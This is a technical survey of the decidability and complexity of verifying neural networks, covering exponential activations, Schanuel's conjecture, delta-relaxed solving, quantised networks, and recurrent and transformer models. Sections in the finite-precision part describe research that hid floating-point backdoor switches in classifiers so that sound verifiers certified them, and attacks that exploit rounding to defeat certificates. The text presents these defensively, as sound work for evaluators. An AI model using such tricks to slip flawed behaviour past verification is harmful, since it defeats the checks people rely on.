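If one of these functions occurs only at the end of a ReLU network, the verifier can often remove it. Softmax keeps the order of its inputs, so the most probable class is the one with the highest score, and a robustness property can refer to the scores directly. A condition such as σ(z) ≤ 0.9 becomes z ≤ ln 9. If the weights and input ranges are rational, the largest possible z is also rational. Since ln 9 is irrational, the two always differ, and a program can determine which is larger by computing enough digits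 of ln 9.

The exponential cannot be removed this way when it is inside the network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects such networks to Tarski's 1951 question of whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable if the exponential function is added to addition, multiplication and order.

A solution to Tarski's problem would also settle verification. For a sigmoid unit with input z and output h, the formula contains the condition

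(eᶻ + 1)h = eᶻ.

Similar conditions describe tanh and softmax, so a decision procedure for the first-order theory of the reals with exponentiation would decide any first-order property of a network with these functions.

Isac and colleagues also proved a converse for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU, which outputs ln(max(0, z) + 1). They first show that a query about such a network can express logarithms. For any x between 0 and 1,

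σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Here σ⁻¹(x) is the input for which a sigmoid unit outputs x, and tanh⁻¹(x) is the corresponding input for tanh. For x = ½ the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, and their sum is −0.693, which is ln ½. NLReLU alone gives the logarithms of larger numbers.

A query that combines logarithms with linear conditions can express multiplication, because c = ab holds for positive numbers exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. It can also express exponentials. Using a theorem of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, Isac and colleagues conclude that a sound and complete verifier that always halted on such networks would solve Tarski's problem.

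The converse depends on NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would imply that verification is decidable, but verification might still be decidable if the answer is negative. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer.

### Schanuel's conjecture

Adding the exponential function rules out quantifier elimination, as Berarducci and Gallinaro explain, but Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula is still equivalent to one with only "there exists" quantifiers. It follows that no formula can define the integers, just as none can in the theory without the exponential, so the usual way of proving undecidability does not work.

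Macintyre and Wilkie then proved that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture matters because an algorithm has to recognise when two expressions are exactly equal. Computing more digits will eventually distinguish two different numbers, but it can never confirm that two numbers are equal.

Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers applies to numbers x₁, …, xₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are zero. It states that among the 2n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, e^(x₁), …, e^(xₙ), some n together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, apart from the trivial 0 = 0. For example, if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = e, the list is 1, e, e, eᵉ, and the two numbers that satisfy no such equation can only be e and eᵉ. The conjecture therefore implies that eᵉ is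 irrational, which nobody has proved.

The conjecture has already been proved for the special case where all the xᵢ are algebraic, meaning roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) identifies this case as the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. The theorem implies that ln 9 is irrational, the fact that made the condition σ(z) ≤ 0.9 decidable. It no longer applies in a deeper network, where exponentials occur inside other exponentials.

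Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof of decidability in 2026, also assuming the conjecture. They list a few axioms:

- The numbers obey the usual rules for addition, multiplication and order.
- Every non-empty set that a formula defines has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound.
- The exponential function is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0.

If Schanuel's conjecture is true, these axioms prove or refute every sentence about the real exponential. A program can then decide a sentence by listing all proofs from the axioms until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. Since the axioms are true of the real numbers, any answer the program finds is correct even if the conjecture is false, but without the conjecture there is no guarantee that the program stops. Such a search is far too slow for practical verification.

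The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović assumed it to prove a result about the common zeros of two functions built from polynomials and exponentials. AI systems settled many famous problems that year, so this could change quickly. A proof would show that verification is decidable for networks with sigmoid, tanh and softmax, but wouldn't by itself bound the running time. A disproof would leave Tarski's question open, because Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture.

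### Sine and the integers

The theory with the sine function is undecidable because the zeros of sine can define the integers. The conditions 3 < p < 4 and sin p = 0 hold only for p = π. For this p, a real number x is an integer exactly when sin(px) = 0.

Even sentences with only "there exists" quantifiers are then undecidable. A polynomial equation P(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution in integers exactly when there are real numbers p, x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy

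3 < p < 4, sin p = 0, sin(px₁) = 0, …, sin(pxₙ) = 0 and P(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0.

By Matiyasevich's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every P. Networks with sine units and squaring units can compute all the expressions in these conditions, so their reachability problem is undecidable if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The argument fails if every input must lie in a bounded box. Between −10 and 10, for example, sine has only seven zeros. The condition sin(px) = 0 then limits x to finitely many integers, and a polynomial equation restricted to finitely many integers is decidable by trying them all. Bounding the inputs of a feedforward network with continuous activations also bounds the input to each sine unit. In a formula that allows division, bounding x is not enough, because sin(1/x) has infinitely many zeros between 0 and 1.

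This proof of undecidability no longer works if the inputs are bounded, but bounding them does not give a decision procedure. Testing for exact equality is still a problem with sine, as it is with the exponential.

### Allowing a small error

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 how to avoid the problem of exact equality. Their method takes a formula and a positive number δ, such as 0.001. Every variable must range over a bounded interval, and a program must be able to compute every function to any desired precision. Exponentials, sines, products and networks built from them all qualify.

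The method relaxes each condition by δ. For example, y ≥ 3 becomes y ≥ 2.999. When a verifier uses it to look for a counterexample, it gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that no input satisfies the original conditions. There is no counterexample, so the property holds exactly.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that some input satisfies the relaxed conditions. This may be a real counterexample or a near miss.

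If there is a near miss but no exact counterexample, both answers are correct and the method may return either. This freedom makes the problem decidable, because the method never has to determine whether two numbers are exactly equal.

An example network has one input x between −2 and 2, two sigmoid units, and output y = σ(x) + σ(−x). The output is always exactly 1, but a numerical tool starts without this information. The table shows the possible answers for three properties, with δ = 0.001.

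| Property | Is it true? | Relaxed counterexample | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.01 | Yes | y > 1.009, which no input satisfies | "Unsatisfiable" |
| y ≤ 1 | Yes | y > 0.999, which every input satisfies | Either |
| y ≤ 0.9 | No | y > 0.899, which every input satisfies | "δ-satisfiable" |

Tools such as dReal find these answers by dividing the input range into pieces and computing interval bounds for each one. On the whole range, each sigmoid is at most 0.881, so the bound on y is 1.76. On a piece of width w, the bound is at most 1 + w/4, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. A hundred pieces of width 0.04 are therefore enough to prove y ≤ 1.01. Proving y ≤ 1.001 this way takes about a thousand pieces, and no number of pieces is enough to prove y ≤ 1.

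Allowing an error also lowers the complexity. If the functions are computable in polynomial time, then under mild assumptions Gao, Avigad and Clarke's problem for sentences with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is in the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as for exact linear arithmetic. Isac and colleagues report that reachability with an error tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks. In the example with variable weights, p₁ = 0.707 and p₂ = q = 1.414 satisfy one equation exactly and miss the other by 0.0003, so a search with δ = 0.001 accepts them, although the exact solution is irrational.

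The user should check where the formula allows the error. If the whole network is a single function in the formula, δ applies only to conditions on its output. If each hidden unit has its own variable and equation, each equation can be off by up to δ, and later weights can magnify the error. With a weight of 100, an error of 0.001 in one unit changes the next unit's input by 0.1. A "δ-satisfiable" answer is then weaker evidence about the real network, so the user should run the network on the reported input to see whether it violates the property. An "unsatisfiable" answer is exact in either case.

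A verifier can also repeat the search with smaller and smaller δ. Suppose the property is y ≤ t for all inputs in a box, and M is the largest value that y takes there. If M < t, the search eventually proves the property. If M > t, testing more and more closely spaced inputs eventually finds a counterexample. The process runs forever only if M = t, so for properties of this kind, the unsolved problem about the exponential concerns only that case. An engineer who can accept a limit of 1.01 instead of 1 may avoid this problem.

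The main alternative is to enclose each smooth function between straight lines and use a verifier for piecewise linear networks. A line through the ends of a piece of width w differs from the sigmoid by at most about 0.012w². With seven equal pieces, the error is less than 0.004 per unit. In the example, the lines for σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to exactly 1, so y ≤ 1.008. This bound is tighter than the one from a hundred pieces with interval bounds. The verifier must include the approximation error in its conditions, because otherwise it proves a property of the approximation and not of the original network.

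Piecewise linear approximation is usually better for networks with many inputs, since dividing each of ten inputs into a hundred pieces would give 10²⁰ boxes. It also lets the user run fast tools developed for ReLU networks. Gao, Avigad and Clarke's method is better suited to problems with few variables but functions that are hard to approximate with lines, such as the products and sines in a model of an aircraft's motion. Engineers use it to check safety certificates for controllers in which a small network acts on a physical system with few variables.

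## Networks that compute in finite precision

A deployed network stores each number in a limited number of bits, usually 4, 8, 16 or 32. It never computes an exact sigmoid, so the unsolved problem about the exponential function does not arise. Every property of a feedforward network in a finite number format is decidable, because the network has finitely many possible inputs. However, most verifiers assume exact real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the deployed program.

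### Two number formats

A fixed-point number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of 2. With 8 bits, four of them after the binary point, the numbers run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. The product of 1/16 and 1/2 is 1/32, which the format can't represent, so the hardware rounds it to 0 or 1/16. A sum above 7.9375 overflows, and many systems replace it with 7.9375.

A floating-point number has a limited number of digits and a movable binary point. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1, but it is 2 just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216).

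Engineers usually train networks in floating point and often convert them afterwards to fixed-point numbers with 4 to 8 bits. This conversion, called quantisation, reduces the computing resources needed to run a network.

### Trying every input

A program can decide any property of a finite-precision network by running the network on every possible input. This works for any activation function and any pattern of quantifiers. To look for a backdoor, for example, the program tests every possible trigger on every input.

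The number of inputs is usually far too large to test them all. A picture of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Checking only local robustness barely helps, because about 10³⁷⁴ pictures remain even if each pixel can become at most one shade lighter or darker. A computer that had tested a billion billion pictures per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. The argument that all questions about a computer are decidable because every computer is finite has the same practical weakness. A transformer that accepts inputs of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, so enumeration fails even if its numbers have a fixed width.

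The number of possible inputs can be manageable when a network takes only one or two numbers. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can try in minutes or hours. But two 32-bit numbers have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take almost 600 years to try at a billion per second.

Jia and Rinard made enumeration practical for aircraft collision avoidance in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). They trained networks on a table of recommended advice and added a first step that rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table. The table has 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft, for a total of 860,672 combinations. One processor core ran their larger network on every combination in 0.87 seconds, and the results settle every property of the form "for all permitted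 inputs". A conventional verifier needed 171 seconds for one property. If the engineer tests the deployed program, rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. The drawback is that the aircraft receives the advice for the nearest table entry, although earlier simulations had found such advice effective.

### How the number format affects complexity

If a network's weights are in a finite format, an input that violates the property is a short certificate, which a program can check by running the network. Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore in NP. Finite precision can make a problem easier than it is over the reals. For example, deciding whether uncertain weights can produce an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete over the reals, but it is in NP in a finite format because a program can check a proposed choice of weights and inputs in the same way.

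A well-known result seems to point the other way. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard for specifications in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the output. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that this result is widely misunderstood, and that the richer specifications cause the increase. They classified the main cases for ReLU networks:

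| Weights and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, with a fixed-point format given in the query | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, with a floating-point format of constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, with any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

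The PSPACE results, like the complexity of bit-vector problems, depend on how the query states the width of the numbers. A short query can specify very wide numbers, so a certificate can be exponentially longer than the query. For fixed-point numbers, a program can still check the calculation in polynomial memory by working from the lowest bit upwards, because it only has to store the carries and a few other values. Before adding two floating-point numbers, the program has to line up their digits, which may be exponentially far apart. Whether polynomial memory is enough for floating-point numbers is an open problem.

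The hardness proof of Henzinger and colleagues uses these long numbers as truth tables. Consider the sentence ∀u ∃v (v ≠ u), where u and v are each true or false. A rule for choosing v needs one bit for each value of u. With k "for all" variables, it needs up to 2ᵏ bits, which fit in one very wide number. A single bitwise operation can evaluate part of the formula in all 2ᵏ cases at once. The network's arithmetic connects bits in different positions, which bitwise operations alone cannot do. The hardness thus requires very wide numbers, a network's arithmetic and conditions on bits together. An 8-bit or 32-bit network belongs in the first row of the table, where the complexity is the same as over the reals.

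Quantised networks are still harder to verify in practice. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of an 8-bit ReLU unit into a staircase with up to 256 flat steps, which makes linear programming very inefficient. Rounding also makes units with no activation function nonlinear, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators (2025)* proves that floating-point networks of such units can reproduce any rounded function exactly.

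Henzinger and colleagues translated quantised networks into bit-vector formulas for an SMT solver. They shortened the formulas by working out in advance which values never change and how many bits each variable needs. This made verification up to a thousand times faster than existing methods.

### When rounding invalidates a proof

Suppose a unit has four inputs that always equal 1, with weights 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. Over the reals their weighted sum is 2. In 32-bit floating point, the result depends on the order of addition:

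- 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives 2. The first two terms add up to 2, and 2²⁴ + 2 is in the format, so nothing needs rounding.
- 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. The number 2²⁴ + 1 is not in the format and rounds to 2²⁴. The same happens when the program adds the second 1.

The property "this unit's output is at least 1" is therefore true over the reals and in the first program but false in the second. The order of operations in a real system depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the system processes together.

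In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid units like this in a classifier of handwritten digits, as switches that make it misbehave. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, one of their networks classified 98.11% of the test pictures correctly when it received them ten at a time, and 0.11% when it received them one at a time. They then tested eight verifiers designed to be sound for real numbers. All eight missed both a switch that responds to 32-bit precision and the hardest of three switches that respond to the order of addition. That last switch never activated in any environment the researchers tried, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the precision switch, which worked as designed.

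An attacker may not need to change the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of pictures until a verifier could only just certify them as robust. They then searched nearby for a picture that the running program classified differently. They tried 64 pictures on each of five implementations of the same networks and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations even around unaltered test pictures, within the distance certified for each one.

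These attacks look for cases with almost no margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding also matters at the distances that users normally certify. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found no test image whose certificate failed because of rounding at those distances. It found counterexamples only at distances of about two millionths or less.

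Murray then altered the digit classifier so that its last hidden layer adds a million to every unit and the output layer cancels the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test pictures correctly. A formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic certified 9,549 of the 10,000 pictures, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Rounding therefore seems to be a small risk for an honestly trained network with large margins, but a serious one if an untrusted party supplies the weights.

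### Verifying the code

Software verifiers can analyse the program that runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half of the programs satisfy their stated property. The researchers knew most of the right answers by construction, from counterexamples, or by trying every 32-bit input, but for 125 programs they took the verdict "safe" from real-number verifiers.

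The activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases over the reals, but it can decrease in 32-bit floating point. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994 because the program rounds the denominator up.

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program:

| Tool | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
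| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3% and gave no verdict on 86%. Most of the errors were false alarms. PeSCo's ten errors are more dangerous, because it reported unsafe programs as safe.

ESBMC had the most right answers among the tools that made no errors, but it could handle only very small networks. Of 96 networks that encode logical formulas, it solved 16, none with more than 8 variables. In the 2026 competition, four real-number tools solved every network of this kind, with up to 100 variables. The two sets of networks are not identical, but the difference gives an idea of how much harder verification is at bit-level precision. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, wrong answers fell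 from 10 to none, but right answers also fell, from 231 to 114.

### Choosing a method and checking which one was used

An engineer can keep the speed of real-number methods by adding a proved margin for rounding. Murray's certifier approves an input if, for every competing class,

m − Lε − E > 0.

Here m is the winning class's lead over the other class, L bounds how fast that lead can change with distance in exact real arithmetic, and ε is the distance to certify. E bounds the rounding errors at the tested input and at every input within ε. For example, if m = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the certifier approves the input if E is below 0.2. The bound holds for any order of addition, provided the hardware follows the standard rounding rules.

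The check takes milliseconds, but it certifies fewer inputs. For 32-bit networks, the share of certified test pictures fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% for colour photographs. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the share for colour photographs to 32.95%. The method certified no inputs for 16-bit networks. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

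A guessed margin gives no such guarantee. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999. In Murray's altered classifier, the rounding errors grew a millionfold while the real-number analysis stayed almost the same, so no fixed margin is safe for every network.

Verified interval arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. Szász and colleagues proved that the deployed program's result can still fall outside these bounds if the program adds in a different order from the verifier. In the example with 2²⁴, a verifier that uses the first order gets an interval containing only 2, while a program that uses the second order outputs 0. The verifier therefore has to match the program's order, precision and rounding. Allowing for rounding also loosens the bounds. In Murray's tests,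 the 32-bit mode of the verifier ERAN certified almost nothing on four of five networks.

Another option is to make the deployed arithmetic exact. Sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow, so a suitable fixed-point network avoids the problem, but it has coarser weights and requires the harder search described above.

An evaluator can usually tell from the documentation which method someone used:

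| Method | Main cost | What the documentation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers only | No guarantee for the deployed program | A network file and a property, with no number format |
| Real numbers with a proved margin | Fewer certificates | A formula for the rounding error in a named format |
| Verified interval arithmetic | Looser bounds, tied to one system | Outward rounding and the exact order of operations |
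| Bit-level verification | Only small networks | The source code, number format and mathematical library |
| Enumeration | Only a few coarse inputs | The complete list of inputs and the program that ran them |

A network file in ONNX, the usual exchange format, does not fix the order of additions, so a proof about the file alone cannot assume a particular order. The evaluator should also ask for the processor, library version and number of inputs per batch. *TAO (2025)* mentions FPRev, a tool that can recover the order of additions from a running system. The evaluator can also test the verifier on a network with a hidden precision switch, like those of Szász and colleagues. If the verifier certifies that network as robust, its verdicts do not cover deployment at the precision that activates the switch.

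## Inputs of unbounded length: recurrent networks and transformers

All the procedures so far need a network with a fixed number of inputs. The formula for a digit classifier has one variable for each of its 784 pixels, but a spam filter must read emails of any length. An engineer can write one formula for emails of one word, another for emails of two words, and so on. The claim that the filter is correct on every email combines infinitely many of these formulas, but a first-order sentence must be finite. A sentence of real arithmetic also cannot begin "there exists a sequence of some length", because its quantifiers range over single numbers.

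Theorists therefore start with a more basic question, which is whether any input sequence makes the network produce a given output. They say the network accepts such a sequence, and they call this the emptiness problem because the question is whether the set of accepted sequences is empty. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, give the example of a network that should accept a message only if a value follows every key. Verifying this means checking whether the network accepts any message in which a key has no value after it. Most other properties are at least as hard to verify as emptiness.

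If the symbols come from a finite alphabet, whether the network accepts any sequence is semi-decidable, because a program can run the network on every sequence in order of length, but confirming that the network accepts none is harder.

### A stack in a single number

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its state is a list of numbers h. When it reads a symbol x, it replaces h with f(Ah + Bx + b), where A, B and b contain its weights and f is its activation function. After the last symbol, an output layer computes the answer from h.

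Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992) that recurrent networks with rational weights and exact arithmetic can simulate every Turing machine. Their activation function, clip(z), turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Two ReLU units can compute it as max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1).

The central idea is to store a stack in one number. A stack is a list of symbols that a program can change only at one end, the top. If the symbols are 0 and 1, the network stores the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the top symbol as the first digit after the point. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. A stack with 1 on top of 0 becomes 0.31 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. An empty stack is 0.

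| Operation | Formula | Result for v = 13/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | clip(4v − 2) | 1 |
| Test whether the stack contains anything | clip(4v) | 1, meaning yes |
| Remove the top symbol t | 4v − 2t − 1 | 1/4, a stack containing only 0 |
| Add a symbol s | v/4 + s/2 + 1/4 | 29/64 for s = 0, which is 0.131 in base 4 |

The network can read the top symbol because the encoding leaves a gap between the two possible cases. The number is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2 when the top symbol is 0, and at least 3/4 when it is 1. In ordinary binary, numbers that start 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close, so no continuous function could always distinguish them.

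Two stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine. One holds the symbols to the left of the machine's current position and the other holds the rest, so the machine moves along the tape by transferring a symbol from one stack to the other. Units with values 0 and 1 record the machine's internal state. They also select which operation to apply, since max(0, u − (1 − s)) equals u if s = 1 and 0 if s = 0, for any u between 0 and 1. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), the construction needs 10m + 30 units for a machine with m states. Siegelmann and Sontag found that about 1,000 units are enough for a single network that can run any program.

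It follows that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks. For any program p, one can build a network that starts with p's tape in its state and advances a simulation of p each time it reads a symbol, whatever the symbol is. The network outputs 1 if p has halted and 0 otherwise. If p halts, every long enough sequence produces 1, and if p runs forever, no sequence does. A procedure that decided emptiness would therefore solve the halting problem.

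Bollig's undecidability proof for networks with ReLU units and a sigmoid output starts from Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. In this problem, each letter comes with two binary strings, and a solution is a sequence of letters whose first strings, joined in order, form the same string as their second strings. For example, if α has the strings 1 and 11, and β has 110 and 10, then αβ is a solution, because 1 followed by 110 and 11 followed by 10 both give 1110.

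Bollig's network in effect computes two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of strings, and inserts each new digit directly after the point. After αβ, both numbers are 0.0111 in binary, or 7/16. Every string must start with 1 so that different strings give different numbers. The network accepts a sequence exactly when the two numbers are equal, so it accepts some sequence exactly when the problem has a solution. The network only records its input, and the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of possible inputs.

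### Recurrent networks with limited precision

Both proofs need unlimited precision. Each symbol on the stack takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant binary digits, can hold about 12 symbols. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that the encoding is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which suggests that training would rarely find it.

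If each of D units stores k bits, the state has at most 2^(kD) possible values and the network is a finite automaton. A program can then decide emptiness by following every transition from the starting state until no new states appear. A network of 100 units with 16 bits each can have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, more than 10⁴⁸¹. The problem is still in PSPACE, because a program that guesses the sequence one symbol at a time has to store only the current state and a step count. Emptiness is also decidable with exact arithmetic if the state consists of step units, whose only values are 0 and 1.

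### Attention

A transformer processes a whole sequence at once. It converts each symbol, or token, into a list of numbers and usually adds numbers that depend on the token's position. Attention layers then update these lists. For each position i, an attention head computes a score for every position j, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the lists. A layer can have several heads, and a small feedforward network processes their results at each position. In a transformer encoder, the final list at the last position determines the answer.

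Theorists distinguish three ways to convert scores into weights. For the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7, the weights are:

- **Softmax:** 0.009, 0.484, 0.024 and 0.484.
- **Average hard attention:** 0, ½, 0 and ½. The highest scores share the weight equally.
- **Unique hard attention:** 0, 1, 0 and 0. A fixed rule gives all the weight to the leftmost or the rightmost of the highest scores.

Real transformers use softmax attention, but hard attention is easier to analyse. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends studying hard attention as a step towards understanding real transformers, partly because trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. Many transformers also have a mask, which limits the positions each position can attend to. The causal mask in language models excludes later positions.

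### A transformer that checks tilings

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that emptiness is undecidable for encoders with average hard attention and no mask. For each position i, their encoders receive i and the triangular number 1 + 2 + … + i. A small ReLU network can adjust the attention scores.

The proof is a reduction from a tiling problem in which the tiles fill a triangle. As with Wang tiles, each row represents a Turing machine's tape at one moment. A triangle is large enough because the machine can reach at most one new cell per step. The machine halts exactly when some triangle has a correct tiling that begins with a given first tile and ends with a given final tile. The input word lists the tiles row by row:

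| Row | Positions in the word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

For any set of tiles, a program can construct a transformer with four layers that accepts exactly the words that list such a tiling:

1. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. The triangular numbers below 8 are 1, 3 and 6, so position 8 is in row 3. To count them, a head gives the highest score to the positions whose triangular number is below 8. It then averages a number that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The result is 1/3, from which the second layer recovers the 3.
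2. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbours. The tile after position k is at k + 1. If k is in row i, the tile above it is at k + i + 1, so position 8 is above position 5. A head selects position k + i + 1 by giving each position j the score −|j − (k + i + 1)|, which is highest when j is the right position. Small ReLU networks then check whether the two tiles match.
3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position. The transformer accepts if every check succeeded, the word starts and ends with the required tiles, and its last row is complete.

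This transformer accepts some word exactly when the Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can decide emptiness for all such transformers.

### Logarithmic precision, bounded length and fixed width

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange then examined which restrictions make the problem decidable. It remains undecidable with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to log n for inputs of length n. The numbers in the tiling construction grow only like a power of n, so logarithmic precision can represent them exactly. For a million tiles, the largest triangular number is about 5 × 10¹¹, which fits in 39 bits.

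A limit n on the length of the input makes the problem decidable for every transformer whose output a program can compute. The complexity depends on how the query encodes the limit. In unary notation, which uses n strokes, the query is at least as long as the longest permitted word, so an accepted word is a short certificate and the problem is NP-complete. In decimal notation, a seven-digit limit can allow words of a million tokens, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Both hardness proofs require transformers at least as expressive as the ones that check tilings.

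Storing every number in a fixed number of bits also makes the problem decidable, even with no limit on word length. If the position numbers repeat with some period, the problem is in NEXPTIME for both softmax and average hard attention. A transformer with finitely many values cannot distinguish all long words, so every sufficiently long accepted word contains a piece that can be removed without changing the output. The length of this piece is a multiple of the period. The shortest accepted word is therefore at most exponentially long in the size of the transformer.

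If the position numbers can follow any pattern, the problem at fixed width is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard. The hardness proof needs a transformer that rejects words longer than an exponentially large bound. With periodic position numbers, rejecting those words seems to require an exponentially long period, so Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange have no matching lower bound for that case.

### Counting with softmax attention

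The tiling proof does not cover exact softmax attention, but *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that emptiness is undecidable there too, even with only two attention layers, no position numbers and no mask. The output of such a transformer depends only on how often each token occurs, not on word order.

The proof uses attention to multiply. When all scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight and the head computes a plain average. Take a word with three a's, two b's and an end marker, which makes six tokens:

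1. The first layer averages a number that is 1 at every a and 0 elsewhere, which gives 3/6 = ½.
2. The feedforward network keeps this ½ at the b's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere, using the same formula, max(0, u − (1 − s)), as the recurrent network above.
3. The second layer averages the results, which gives (½ + ½)/6 = 1/6.

This is 3 × 2 divided by 6², the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length. Further layers can multiply by more counts, and a ReLU network can add up the products with any coefficients. A transformer can therefore accept exactly the words whose counts solve a given polynomial equation. Such a transformer accepts some word exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

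Two layers are enough because counts of additional tokens can replace higher powers. For example, x³ = y has a solution exactly when the quadratic equations u = x² and ux = y have a common solution. The construction also works with logarithmic precision. It fails with a single layer of equal weights, and the case of one general softmax layer is open, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026).

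Transformers can learn such counting to some extent. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax models to recognise words in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The models were right on 99% of test words of up to 500 letters, the lengths they had trained on, and on 94% to 97% of words of 501 to 1,000 letters. The undecidability proof needs a transformer that is right about every word of any length, including those that miss a solution by one letter. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training produces transformers like those in the proof.

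### Hard attention and first-order logic over words

Unique hard attention gives a decidable class. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* proves that transformers with unique hard attention, masks and no position numbers accept exactly the sets of words in its title. Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert showed in 1971 that these are the sets that first-order sentences about words can define. In such a sentence, the variables range over positions, x < y means that x comes before y, and each token has a predicate that is true of the positions where it occurs. The requirement that a value immediately follows every key is

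∀x (K(x) → ∃y (x < y ∧ V(y) ∧ ¬∃z (x < z ∧ z < y))).

No sentence of this kind can express that a word has an even number of letters, so these transformers cannot check whether a word does.

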